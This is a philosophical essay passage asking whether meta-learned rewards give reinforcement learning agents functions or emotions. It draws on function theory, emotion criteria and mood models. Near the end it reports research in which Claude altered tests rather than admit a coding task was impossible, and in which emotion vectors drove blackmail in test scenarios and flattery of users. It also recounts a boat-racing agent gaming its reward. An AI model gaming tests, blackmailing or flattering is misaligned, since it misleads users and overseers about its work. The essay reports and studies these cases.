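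The penalty could still have a function if the outer loop kept it because it steered agents away from B. In the same way, Elber-Dorozko allows that telling zebras from tigers would count as a function on the selected-effects theory, although this ability did not evolve separately. But to say that an agent has a mechanism for fear in particular, we would need evidence from the agent itself, such as a test of whether researchers can disable its avoidance of harm without affecting its other choices.

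Elber-Dorozko treats a system's history as evidence of how it works now. Elber-Dorozko does not claim that history makes a system's abilities what they are, and accepts that two systems with different pasts can work in the same way. On this view, cases like Swampman, in which a system's past is no guide to how it works now, are too rare to justify ignoring the past of real brains and machines. Someone who rejects every version of the history requirement could therefore still have good reason to study how an agent was trained.

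## Whether a designer's objective can give a system functions of its own

Suppose that an outer loop has produced a reward function in the right way and that an agent has done its own learning under it. Someone could still object that the whole process served the people who ran the experiment. A thermostat's function is to keep a house at the temperature its owner likes, and the thermostat gets nothing out of a warm house. A penalty that steers an agent away from a bad object might be like that, whereas a rabbit's fear works for the rabbit. Philosophers have debated close relatives of this objection, though apparently not in connection with learned rewards. Applied to them, it would go like this:

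1. The extrinsic reward states what the designers want.
2. A function that comes from what designers want is an artifact's function, and it serves the artifact's makers or users.
3. An emotion's function has to belong to the creature that has the emotion.
4. So training on an extrinsic reward cannot give a state the function of an emotion.

The opening claim has support from machine learning researchers. Zheng and colleagues write that extrinsic rewards capture "the designer's preferences over agent behaviour", and they define a lifetime so that the designer also decides when it ends.

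### Borrowed purposes

Nanay (2006) describes an older argument of the same kind by the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that human thoughts are about things in their own right, while a computer's states are about things only because a programmer gave them that meaning. Nanay reports that the standard reply is to deny that the computer's states get their meaning from the programmer.

Dretske's paper "Can Intelligence Be Artificial?" suggests a reason to take the objection seriously. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the furnace. The strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew that its bending varies with temperature and used that fact. For Dretske, what a state represents can explain a system's behavior only if the system acquired the state through its own dealings with the world.

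A learned reward differs considerably from this thermostat. Zheng and colleagues knew that object B was never worth having, because they had set its value, but they didn't build that knowledge into the reward function. The penalty for approaching B developed because agents that approached it earned less. Dretske might still say that the penalty resembles an instinct, because an agent born with it did not do the learning that produced it. The avoidance that the agent then learns would more plausibly count as its own.

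*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, argues that design and learning are compatible. A machine might acquire a new state that represents something, or an existing state might come to represent something. A designer could therefore install a state at the factory and predict what it would come to represent once the machine was in use, but it would represent this because of the machine's own experience.

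Millikan's derived functions also weaken the objection, because a derived function can still be the system's own. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no earlier chameleon had. On Millikan's account, the pattern gets its function from the evolved mechanism that produced it, and it hides the chameleon itself. Artifacts also derive functions from their makers' intentions. A learned reward could get functions both from engineers' intention that it help agents learn and from the feedback that kept what helped.

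Designers' intentions and feedback can give different answers about whether a system has a function. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, notes that if designers' intentions create functions, the wings of early airplanes had the function of enabling flight even if they couldn't do it. By the same reasoning, a reward network would have the function of helping agents as soon as someone set it up with random parameters. If the function has to come from feedback, the network doesn't have it until some version of the network has helped agents.

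Designers' intentions and training feedback can also conflict as sources of function. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game, with points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race. By its designers' intentions it was malfunctioning, but it was doing exactly what its feedback had reinforced. If training can produce a function that the designers would reject, that function doesn't simply reflect their intentions.

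The extrinsic reward also doesn't always match what designers want. Nobody cares about high scores in Gaspard's randomly generated games. Gaspard wanted a rule that trains agents well and used the scores to find one.

### Breeding for a purpose

Animal breeding more directly challenges the idea that a human standard can produce only an artifact's functions. Suppose a shepherd breeds only from the dogs that are most wary of strangers. After many generations, the dogs are extremely wary because wariness suited the shepherd. Hardly anyone would conclude that the wariness is not really theirs. Kingma argues that selection by humans is a form of natural selection. The shepherd's preferences are part of the dogs' environment, much as bees' preferences are part of a flower's. A flower may have its scent because bees like it, but the scent still helps the flower reproduce.

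An objector can reply that the shepherd started with animals already capable of fear, and that breeding only strengthened a capacity the dogs' wild ancestors had for their own benefit. A learned reward begins as random numbers, so the engineers had no earlier function to adapt.

Kingma's main example, a living cell built from scratch, has no such ancestors either. Synthetic biologists hope to build such cells one day. Kingma imagines a team that follows the published instructions for one, adds some fluorescent molecules and succeeds at the first attempt. Although the new cell is not the offspring of another cell, it is a modified version of a prototype developed through long trial and error, and information from the prototype reached it through human knowledge instead of DNA. Kingma concludes that the new cell can have biological functions based on past selection, as a kidney does.

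This argument shows that human involvement doesn't prevent a history from creating functions. It doesn't show that those functions belong to their bearer in the sense that matters for emotion, because Kingma thinks nearly all artifacts have such histories. Car engines, for example, improved through the copying and selection of earlier engines, but nobody thinks an engine's functions are for the engine's sake.

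The fact that nobody specified what the learned reward should contain doesn't show that its purpose is the system's own. Zheng and colleagues designed worlds in which curiosity and avoidance would be useful, and the outer loop produced rewards that encouraged both. Kingma points out that parts of ordinary machines can also do essential work that their designers never intended. But a purpose can be the designers' even when the means of achieving it surprise them. If a computer search finds a turbine blade shape that no engineer had thought of, the shape still serves the power company.

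So "a function of its own" can mean two things. The first is a function that comes from the system's history rather than from someone declaring it, and a learned reward can have a function of that kind. The second is a function that benefits the system itself when performed, as the dog's wariness does when it keeps the dog from being hurt. Nothing said so far shows that an agent benefits from a high score.

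### Something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open whose goals these are. Drawing on work with soft robots, they propose building machines that have to keep themselves going by regulating themselves in a way similar to living bodies. Living bodies maintain *homeostasis*, keeping conditions such as temperature within the range that life requires. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well the body is doing, and suggest that such machines might have some equivalent of feeling.

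*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tests part of this idea in software. Its neural network identifies handwritten digits. Low digits (0 to 4) reduce the network's own learning rate, and high digits (5 to 9) increase it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can accept or reject the effect of the latest digit. If it identifies the digit as a 7, for example, the proposed change might be from 0.005 to 0.0055. The network simulates learning from recent images at both rates and adopts the new one only if it gives better accuracy.

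The researchers then repeatedly swapped labels, so that, for instance, every 0 was called a nine and every 9 a zero. When the labels stayed the same, the self-regulating network did slightly worse than one with a constant learning rate. With a swap every 100 images, the network with the constant rate fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues did not compare it with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, such as Adam, so the experiment doesn't show that self-regulation is the best solution.

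They say that earlier work had at best a simulated population "culled by the designer's fitness function", and that the simulated agents had no appreciation of this. Their own network's choices do affect its later ability to learn. But the network has little at stake, because people supply the labels that define accuracy and it keeps running however badly it performs. In the published pseudocode, the learning rate also changes according to the digit the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is correct. Mistaking a 2 for a 7 therefore has the same effect on the learning rate as correctly identifying a 7, whereas a poisonous mushroom still harms someone who mistakes it for an edible one.

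The *organizational* theory of Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gives a more general account of what it is for a part to serve its own system. On this account, a part has a function if it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. A heart pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, and the heart would die without the body. The system must also have different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. This rules out a candle flame, which keeps itself burning by melting wax but has no such parts.

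The organizational theory appeals to some philosophers who study designed organisms. In *Biological interests, normative functions, and synthetic biology*, Holm argues that a theory based on natural selection can't explain how these organisms could have interests that don't derive from ours, because the organisms lack the necessary history. He proposes an organizational account instead. *Organism and Artifact?* defends the same approach for what it calls Paley organisms, which are living things produced by intelligent design rather than by evolution or a cosmic accident. Kingma disagrees with the claim about history, but all sides accept that a designed organism can have biological functions.

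The organizational theory gives little support for attributing functions to learned rewards. An agent's avoidance of object B does nothing to keep the agent running, because the computer would run it anyway. But helping an organism survive is only one of the function-creating processes on Shea's list, which Butlin follows, so a mechanism that doesn't help preserve its system could still have a function from another.

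A demand for self-maintenance is also not really a history requirement, since Swampman would meet it as soon as he began to breathe. Someone who says that a trained agent lacks emotions because nothing is at stake for it is therefore adding a condition about its present life. Improving the agent's training history would meet that condition only if it also changed how the agent exists now.

There is reason to doubt that every emotion or motive must help keep an individual alive. Singh and colleagues recount the decline of psychologist Clark Hull's once influential theory that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. Experimenters found that hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Exploration probably helped their ancestors reproduce, but it met no immediate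 bodily need. Some behavior even endangers the individual, as when a bird fakes a broken wing to lure a fox away from its nest.

Organizational theorists can reply that parents and offspring form a larger system that maintains itself across generations. But if larger systems count, perhaps people and AI systems could form one too. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers three possible sources for an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, something more like the purposes of a wasp, or the human-AI system as a whole. One could say that researchers preserve the weights of a useful learning rule, and that the rule helps their research continue. But this stretches the theory a long way, because a body needs its heart to survive, while most researchers would manage well without Disco103.

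### Whether failure shortens an agent's existence

One practical way to look for stakes is to ask whether doing badly shortens an agent's existence. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that in ordinary reinforcement learning, reaching a terminal state only triggers a reset and may mean success or failure. In the Empty Rooms of Zheng and colleagues, for example, an episode ends when the agent finds the goal. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent *mortal* only if it can reach a state where it cannot continue or recover and no reset restores it.

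DiscoRL's agents fail this test. An agent is reset only when its step budget runs out, so the worst player lasts as long as the best one with the same budget. A bad move may end an Atari game early, but the agent then starts another. In Gaspard's training games, every episode lasts exactly 128 steps whatever the agent does. The agents of Zheng and colleagues also have fixed-length lifetimes.

If agents trained by a learning rule score poorly, an evolutionary search may delete the rule, but the agents would have been discarded whatever their scores. In animals, what happens to an individual affects whether its traits spread. A rabbit that a fox catches has no more young, so whatever made it careless is less likely to spread.

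An engineer could easily make DiscoRL pass the test by deleting any agent whose score fell too low. This seems unlikely to give the agents a stake in anything, since each would run exactly as before until it was deleted. Christov-Moore and colleagues set stricter conditions, under which the world must be able to damage the agent's sensors, its means of acting or its decision-making, and the agent must drift toward a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. A modest example would be a robot whose motors weaken as its battery runs down and which has to find its own charger.

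*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an artificial agent that moves toward "its own oblivion" when it is wrong about how to meet its needs. The paper requires different needs to be kept separate, because adding them up hides hard limits on what the agent can survive. An animal that is dying of thirst can't make up for it by eating more. The objective J(η) of the outer loops described earlier is a single total, so a large enough gain in one place can make up for any loss in another.

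The objection therefore fairly describes these agents as having nothing at stake. How much this counts against their having emotions depends on whether emotions must serve the needs of a living or self-maintaining body. Damasio's view of feelings suggests that they must, but neither Butlin's nor Garson's account of functions requires it.

### Flies, food or small dark things

Even if a learned penalty has a function, the same training history can fit several descriptions of that function. For example, one could describe the penalty for approaching object B as raising a score, steering the agent toward better objects, or protecting it from harm, but only the last description sounds much like fear.

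Philosophers know this problem from a long debate about frogs and toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Where these animals evolved, most such things were flies or other edible insects, so the state that triggers the snap helped their ancestors catch flies, get food and hit small, dark, moving things all at once. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the state's function is to detect food, but has only had bad luck if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

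Some of these descriptions are compatible because they describe steps in one process. Snapping catches flies, which feed the frog, which lets it live and reproduce. Reproduction is the last step for every evolved trait, so citing it doesn't distinguish snapping from the others. A game score has the same place in an outer loop. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example of toads hunting flies, and suggests that a language model's weights likewise get their function from helping to reduce training error. That may be true, but it applies equally to every useful part of the model. Curiosity and avoidance can both raise the score, so raising it can't be the whole function of either. This also makes the designers' objective seem less important, since producing offspring isn't fear's only function.

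"Food" and "small dark moving things" are competing accounts of what the frog's state is about, because they classify the pellet differently. Millikan holds that the state is about food, since the rest of the frog's feeding system can't do its job with anything else. Neander holds that it is about something small, dark and moving, since the frog's visual system has the job of responding to those features. Millikan's approach suggests that the penalty is about whatever lowers an agent's lifetime return, while Neander's suggests that it is about the features by which the reward network recognizes B. In the original experiment B was never worth more than zero, so no case arose in which the outer loop would favor one over the other.

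Testing the finished system on unfamiliar objects would show how the penalty generalizes, but not why training kept it. Feeding pellets to frogs has the same limitation. To narrow down the function, researchers have to separate the rival descriptions *during* training, which is far easier with software than with frogs.

Gaspard's games do this for one pair of descriptions. An agent could score well by copying the random strategy that each game rewards, or by seeking the highest total reward. Gaspard deliberately included four games in which a standard learning algorithm had earned more than the random strategy. Agents trained with GREMLIN also beat the strategy in all four, though they needed more experience. There were only two agents per game, but the result suggests the rule does more than train agents to copy.

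A similar experiment could distinguish "avoiding harm" from "avoiding a bad object". Suppose a lifetime has 50 episodes, and the hazard looks different in each new lifetime, so no fixed feature identifies it. In one set of worlds, an agent that touches the hazard immediately loses 0.25 points, and there is no other effect. In a second set, the agent loses no points at the time, but touching the hazard injures it, and it then earns 0.01 points less in every later episode. Researchers would train a separate reward function on each set.

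| Episode in which the agent touches the hazard | Total cost of an immediate loss | Total cost of an injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

An injury and an immediate loss do almost equal average harm over a whole lifetime, but an injury matters less as the end approaches. If the outer loop keeps a penalty because it protects the agent's future abilities, the penalty should be strong early in life and fade later, while a penalty for an immediate loss should stay about the same. The reward network of Zheng and colleagues could probably learn this timing, since it learned to anticipate a change in the objects' values. Researchers could then switch the two sets of worlds partway through training and see whether each penalty changed to match. If it did, they would have good evidence of which effect had maintained it.

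Some descriptions would still coincide. Every injury in these worlds lowers the agent's later score, so protecting its abilities cannot be distinguished from protecting its score. Researchers could add injuries that never lower the score, but an outer loop that measures only the score would not select for keeping a penalty on them. It can favor avoiding harm only where its designers have made harm lower the score.

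## Whether the learned signals do what emotions do

If an outer loop kept a penalty because it protected agents from injury, the penalty would have a function, but that would not be enough to make it an emotion, since kidneys have functions too. The argument's third premise is that nested optimization has produced states that do what emotions do. Testing this premise requires a description of what emotions do that could apply to something without a brain or a face.

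### Criteria for emotion

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs has worked on such a description for more than a decade. Adolphs and Andler introduce the approach by imagining intelligent aliens who have no concept of consciousness and want to explain how animals on Earth behave. The aliens could easily explain reflexes, since each links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement. But an antelope may react to the sight, sound or smell of a lion, and it may freeze, run or fight. The aliens would have to suppose that something inside the antelope connects these causes and effects. Adolphs and Andler think that one class of these internal states would roughly match what people call emotions.

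Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, describe properties that these states share across species:

- *Valence*: the state is positive or negative, and opposite states tend to produce opposite behavior, such as approach and withdrawal.
- *Scalability*: the state varies in strength, and behavior may change in kind as it grows. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant but squirts ink and jets away when it comes close.
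- *Persistence*: the state outlasts whatever set it off. Fruit flies stay restless after a series of air puffs.
- *Generalization*: the state carries over to other situations. Honeybees that researchers had shaken hard went on to treat an ambiguous smell as bad news.
- *Breadth*: the state changes many things at once. A fear-like state can make a mammal freeze or flee, raise its heart rate and stress hormones, and alter its attention.

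Anderson and Adolphs treat breadth as part of generalization, but it is worth separating because a signal can easily have one without the other.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, adds *priority*, the power to take over from slower, deliberate control. Someone who stopped to weigh the options in front of a charging tiger would probably be killed. Adolphs thinks that emotions inherited priority and valence from reflexes, and that the other properties distinguish emotions from reflexes. A crayfish's escape response, for example, is a reflex with a narrow trigger that is either on or off and ends quickly. Birds' courtship displays fall in between, because they last longer and follow complicated sequences but still have narrow triggers. Adolphs allows that the exact boundary may be a matter of convention.

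He also excludes hunger and thirst, because they are not about anything in the animal's surroundings, and moods, because they last too long. He doubts that the brain's reward system counts as an emotion, because it helps animals learn about almost anything and produces such varied behavior. The same doubt applies to learned reward functions, which are more like a reward system than like fear.

Other researchers would draw up different lists. *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions, calls lists like this one prescriptive, because they specify what a researcher will mean by "emotion" instead of describing how people use the word. It adds that different prescriptions give different answers about which animals have emotions. The 2014 list is fairly inclusive. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* applies it to how flies move around an open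 arena. Good and bad treatments had opposite effects, longer isolation had larger effects, and most of the effects lasted after the treatment ended.

Adolphs and Andler combine their functional approach with a condition about history. They say that a duplicate like Swampman would have no emotions at first, which is close to the feedback version of the history requirement. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino objects that this condition conflicts with their functional approach. If the aliens can identify emotions from what animals do now, the duplicate has emotions too, since it can do all the same things. But if only history fixes an emotion's function, the aliens can't discover that function by watching what animals do now.

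They reply that they need both ideas of function. Present behavior is good evidence of what a state is for, because real animals have histories, but only the history distinguishes a working emotion from a faulty one. A laboratory rat that has learned to fear a tone gains nothing by freezing, but we still don't say its fear is there "to help the experimenter publish an article in *Nature*". Scarantino is right that a state can have one kind of function without the other, as in the duplicate's case. This is useful for assessing trained agents, because one can check what a signal does before deciding whether it has the right kind of history.

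### Reward, surprise, mood and emotion

Imagine an animal that feeds in a group of fruit trees. Its reward function, which determines how rewarding each fruit is, is a standing rule rather than a passing state. If the animal expects two fruits and finds three, it has a momentary prediction error of one. Several such surprises may put it in a good mood that affects how it responds to the next tree. If it then sees a leopard in the branches, it stops eating, stares, and gets ready to run, and this response is an emotion about the leopard.

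*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) argues that mood tracks whether rewards are getting better or worse. Rain may make every tree more fruitful, so an animal that updates its expectations one tree at a time will learn slowly. If good surprises improve its mood, and a good mood makes each later fruit seem better, its expectations will rise faster. The same mechanism helps in spring, when one increase in fruit predicts another.

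*Navigating Uncertainty* gives the equations of a model of this kind by Eldar and Yael Niv. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with those used earlier, they are

perceived reward = r × b^m

new mood = tanh(m + k(r − Q − m))

where r is the actual reward, Q is the expected reward and m is the current mood, between −1 and 1. The number b sets how strongly mood colors rewards, k sets how quickly mood changes, and tanh is a curve that keeps mood within its limits. Say that b is 1.5 and k is 0.3, and that the animal expects two fruits from each of four trees. The first three trees have improved and the fourth has not.

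| Tree | Actual fruit | Mood on arrival | Perceived fruit | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.29 | 3.38 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.47 | 3.62 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The same amount of extra fruit has a larger effect each time. At the fourth tree, the animal is pleasantly surprised even though nothing there has changed. That reaction is mistaken in this case, but it is reasonable if trees tend to improve together.

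The evidence for the first half of this theory, that surprises drive mood, is strong. Eldar and colleagues describe a gambling experiment in which people's happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also found, in several later data sets, that prediction errors affected momentary mood more than the expected values of the gambles did.

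Eldar and colleagues cite an experiment with slot machines for the second half of the claim, that mood changes how rewards seem. Between two rounds, participants won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, the winners later preferred machines from the second round and the losers preferred those from the first, although the odds were similar. A bad mood could also reinforce itself by making outcomes seem worse, which causes more disappointment. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such loops contribute to depression and bipolar disorder.

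The recurrent reward networks described earlier could probably learn a bias of this kind, since they receive the task's reward and a record of the whole lifetime. Researchers could test this by training one in worlds where the values of all objects rise and fall together. If it learned something like a mood, a good surprise from one object would raise the reward the network gave for another. But on Adolphs's account, even a perfect artificial mood would not be an emotion.

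### Emotions that engineers write by hand

Researchers have been adding emotions to reinforcement learning agents since the 1990s. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on the subject. Some of the agents have simulated bodily needs. In an early design by Gadanho and Hallam, an agent became afraid when it collided with things, though less easily if it was hungry or restless. Other systems calculate overall well-being by adding up how far each need is from its ideal level and subtracting the total from a constant.

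Other designs start from *appraisal*, the idea in psychology that emotions arise from evaluating a situation as, for example, new, relevant or under control. One formula measures how long ago the agent was last in a place as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since that visit. It gives 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. Adding this number to the reward makes the agent prefer places it has not visited lately, without any outer loop.

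The third approach uses the agent's value estimates directly. Salichs and Malfaz set an agent's fear of a situation equal to the worst value it had ever estimated there. Jacobs and colleagues identify fear with the negative part of a situation's value and hope with the positive part. "Fear" therefore stands for a count of collisions in one system, the worst past estimate in another and a negative current estimate in a third. "Control" has variously meant an absence of obstacles, a high rate of success and many previous visits to the same place. Moerland and colleagues consider translating psychological concepts into agreed formulas a basic problem for the field.

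They also show that agents in this research need not learn their emotions. Engineers choose a quantity, connect it to the agent and give it an emotional name. In the work on learned rewards, by contrast, the outer loop found the signal and the researchers named it afterward. This helps the argument, because nobody designed the signal to look like an emotion, but it does not make the name more accurate.

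### Learning rules and brain chemistry

Moerland and colleagues list several roles that emotion can have in a learning agent. It can change the reward, the agent's representation of its situation, the choice of action, or the settings of the learning process, a role they call meta-learning. In some systems, emotion has no effect. Learned reward functions have the first of these roles, and learned update rules are closest to meta-learning.

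In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four brain chemicals regulate learning: dopamine carries the prediction error, serotonin sets the discount factor γ, noradrenaline sets how random the choice of action is, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. The lower discount factor that made the agent in the hallway give up the chest would correspond to a drop in serotonin.

These chemicals reach large parts of the brain, and many have a role in mood, stress or arousal. If Doya is roughly right, some of what people call an emotional state consists of temporary changes in how the brain learns and chooses. That would make learned update rules a serious candidate for something like affect. The methods that tune γ during training adjust one of Doya's settings, and DiscoRL's meta-network can change the whole target that an agent learns from.

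The closest match is probably the record that DiscoRL's meta-network keeps through an agent's lifetime. Luo's experiments with mismatched records showed that it persists, reflects past experience and affects how the agent learns from what happens next. Mood has the same three properties in Eldar's theory, though Luo did not describe the record as a mood.

Doya's hypothesis gives each chemical one main job, but the evidence is less tidy. Eldar and colleagues, for instance, connect low serotonin with weaker learning from bad outcomes, which would involve the learning rate rather than the discount factor, the setting Doya assigns to serotonin. Adjusting a learning setting is also not enough for an emotion, since an animal should learn faster when its surroundings change quickly, whether the change is a new predator or a new kind of berry.

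### Four learned signals

The table applies the criteria to three signals from Zheng and colleagues' experiments and one from DiscoRL. Neither Adolphs nor the researchers who produced the signals have made this comparison.

| Signal | Valence | Graded intensity | Persistence | Generalization | Broad coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for visiting new places | Positive | In size | Until the agent finds the goal | Any unvisited place | No |
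| Learned avoidance of object B | Negative | In size | A standing dislike, not a passing state | Untested beyond B | No |
| Negative reward before a change | Negative | In size | Several episodes | Whichever object the agent prefers | Slight |
| DiscoRL's anticipatory predictions | Unclear | In size | Brief | Many different games | Untested |

All four signals are numbers, so they can vary in size. No experiment has shown that a larger signal produces a different kind of behavior, the way a closer predator does in the octopus.

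Zheng and colleagues write that "curiosity about uncertain states can naturally emerge" in their agents. "Curiosity" is a reasonable interpretation of a reward for unvisited squares, but "thoroughness" would fit as well, and neither word adds to the evidence. The signal affects only where the agent goes. It is also uncertain whether curiosity is an emotion. According to Adolphs, the core positive emotions seem to be mating and play.

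The avoidance of object B is closest to fear, but a person can avoid olives all their life without fearing them. The agent lacks a state that begins when it meets B and then affects how it responds to other things. After a snake startles someone, they watch the path more carefully and may jump at a stick. Researchers could look for a similar effect by checking whether an agent that has just run into B becomes more cautious about an unfamiliar object. The original experiment gave little opportunity to see this effect because reaching any object ended the episode.

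The negative reward before a change has a somewhat wider effect, since it loosens the agent's commitment to its current habits. Zheng and colleagues say that the agent becomes "intrinsically motivated not to commit too firmly". This signal is more like an alarm clock than foreboding or restlessness, because it depends on how much of the lifetime has passed and nothing in the agent's surroundings sets it off. It also isn't a mood in Eldar's sense, because moods follow surprises and this signal comes before the first one.

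DiscoRL's predictions generalize best, because the same rule produces them in agents playing very different games, but their valence is unclear. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions rise before large rewards, which might be called "excitement." But they also forecast how varied an agent's choices will be, and varied choices are neither good nor bad in themselves.

All four also lack priority, because they affect behavior only through learning. If an engineer turned off an agent's learning and then deleted the reward network, the agent would act as before. DiscoRL's agents choose their actions from their policy, so with learning turned off, an engineer could also delete their prediction outputs without changing how they act. Fear, in contrast, immediately affects what an animal does, even if the animal learns nothing from the experience.

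The learned reward is therefore more like a process that builds emotional responses than like an emotional response. If training has given any of these agents an emotion, it is more likely to be in the activity of the agent's own network, which the learned reward or update rule has shaped, but nobody seems to have looked for one there.

### A test for coordination

An agent in a grid world can't show broad coordination because it can do little besides move in four directions, and it has no heart rate, gaze or appetite. A fair test would need an agent with several abilities that can vary independently. For example, researchers could train a simulated animal that walks, eats, turns its eyes, warns companions and chooses what to store in a limited memory. A learned reward would pass from one lifetime to the next, as in the work of Zheng and colleagues, and the world would contain several kinds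 of predator.

After training, the researchers would turn off learning and search the agent's network for a pattern of activity that appears near any predator, whatever it looks or sounds like. They would then produce the pattern artificially in a safe place. If it works like fear, the agent should stop eating, look around, call out and store more of what it sees. Activating the pattern more strongly should have stronger effects, perhaps making the agent flee rather than just watch, and some of the effects should continue for a while after the researchers stop.

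The researchers would also suppress the pattern while a real predator approached. The protective responses should then weaken together, while the agent can still walk, see and eat normally. An unrelated pattern of the same strength should not have these effects. The researchers would also need to rule out that one response simply causes the others, since an agent that runs away will stop eating whether or not anything coordinates the two. They could hold the agent in place and check whether its gaze, calls and memory still changed.

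Adolphs describes a human case that resembles the suppression test. A patient known as S.M. had damage to both amygdalae, brain structures important for fear. She did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant, and she handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear. Yet she could say what frightens people and how frightened people behave. She had the concept of fear but lacked much of the state, and Adolphs says a large language model would be like her in that respect.

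### Emotion patterns in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, makes this comparison look too simple. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models, write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral writing, to reduce interference from other features of the text. This gave them a characteristic pattern of activity, or *emotion vector*, for each word.

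The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully says that they have taken Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the dose in the message rises from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector becomes more active. The user isn't expressing terror, so the vector seems to reflect how the model evaluates the situation, although the danger is to the user and not to the model.

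To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, compared with 583 for helping to defraud elderly people. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activity while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand.

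Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also influence how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail in test scenarios, or cheats on tasks. These effects are harder to explain by saying that the added pattern only makes an activity sound more or less pleasant. Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, reports that when the model had to write code that could not work, it sometimes altered the tests instead of admitting that the task was impossible. Its "desperate" pattern tended to be active when it did this. Artificially activating the pattern led the model to cheat in situations where it usually does not.

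The model's representation of desperation changes what it does, whereas S.M.'s knowledge of fear did not keep her away from snakes. These emotion vectors also meet more of Adolphs's criteria than any of the four learned signals do. The main dimension along which the vectors differ corresponds closely to how positive or negative people rate the emotions, and another dimension corresponds to intensity. Many situations activate the same vector, and a single vector can contribute to different behavior, such as cheating in one situation and blackmail in another.

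The vectors resemble emotions least in how long they persist. They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is currently processing, including a user's or a fictional character's, rather than a lasting emotional state of the assistant. The researchers also trained a detector for emotions that a speaker has but isn't showing. It did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so an emotional state might be available to it without being continuously active. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

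The model first learned to predict text written mostly by people, and representing a character's emotions helps to predict what the character will say or do. Further training then taught it to act as an assistant. This history behind the patterns is very different from tuning a reward across lifetimes, where each untrained agent in a series starts with an inherited reward function. Systems with a history more like evolution and development have so far produced signals that do little of what emotions do. The model does more of it, but it learned about emotions from people, who already had them.

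Claude's patterns might still meet the feedback version of the history requirement. Training on human text would explain why the model represents desperation, but meeting the requirement depends on whether feedback kept the pattern because of what it does for the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have adapted the mechanisms to guide the assistant's behavior. Researchers could test this by repeating the assistant training while blocking the pattern's influence on the model's answers, and checking whether the pattern develops differently.
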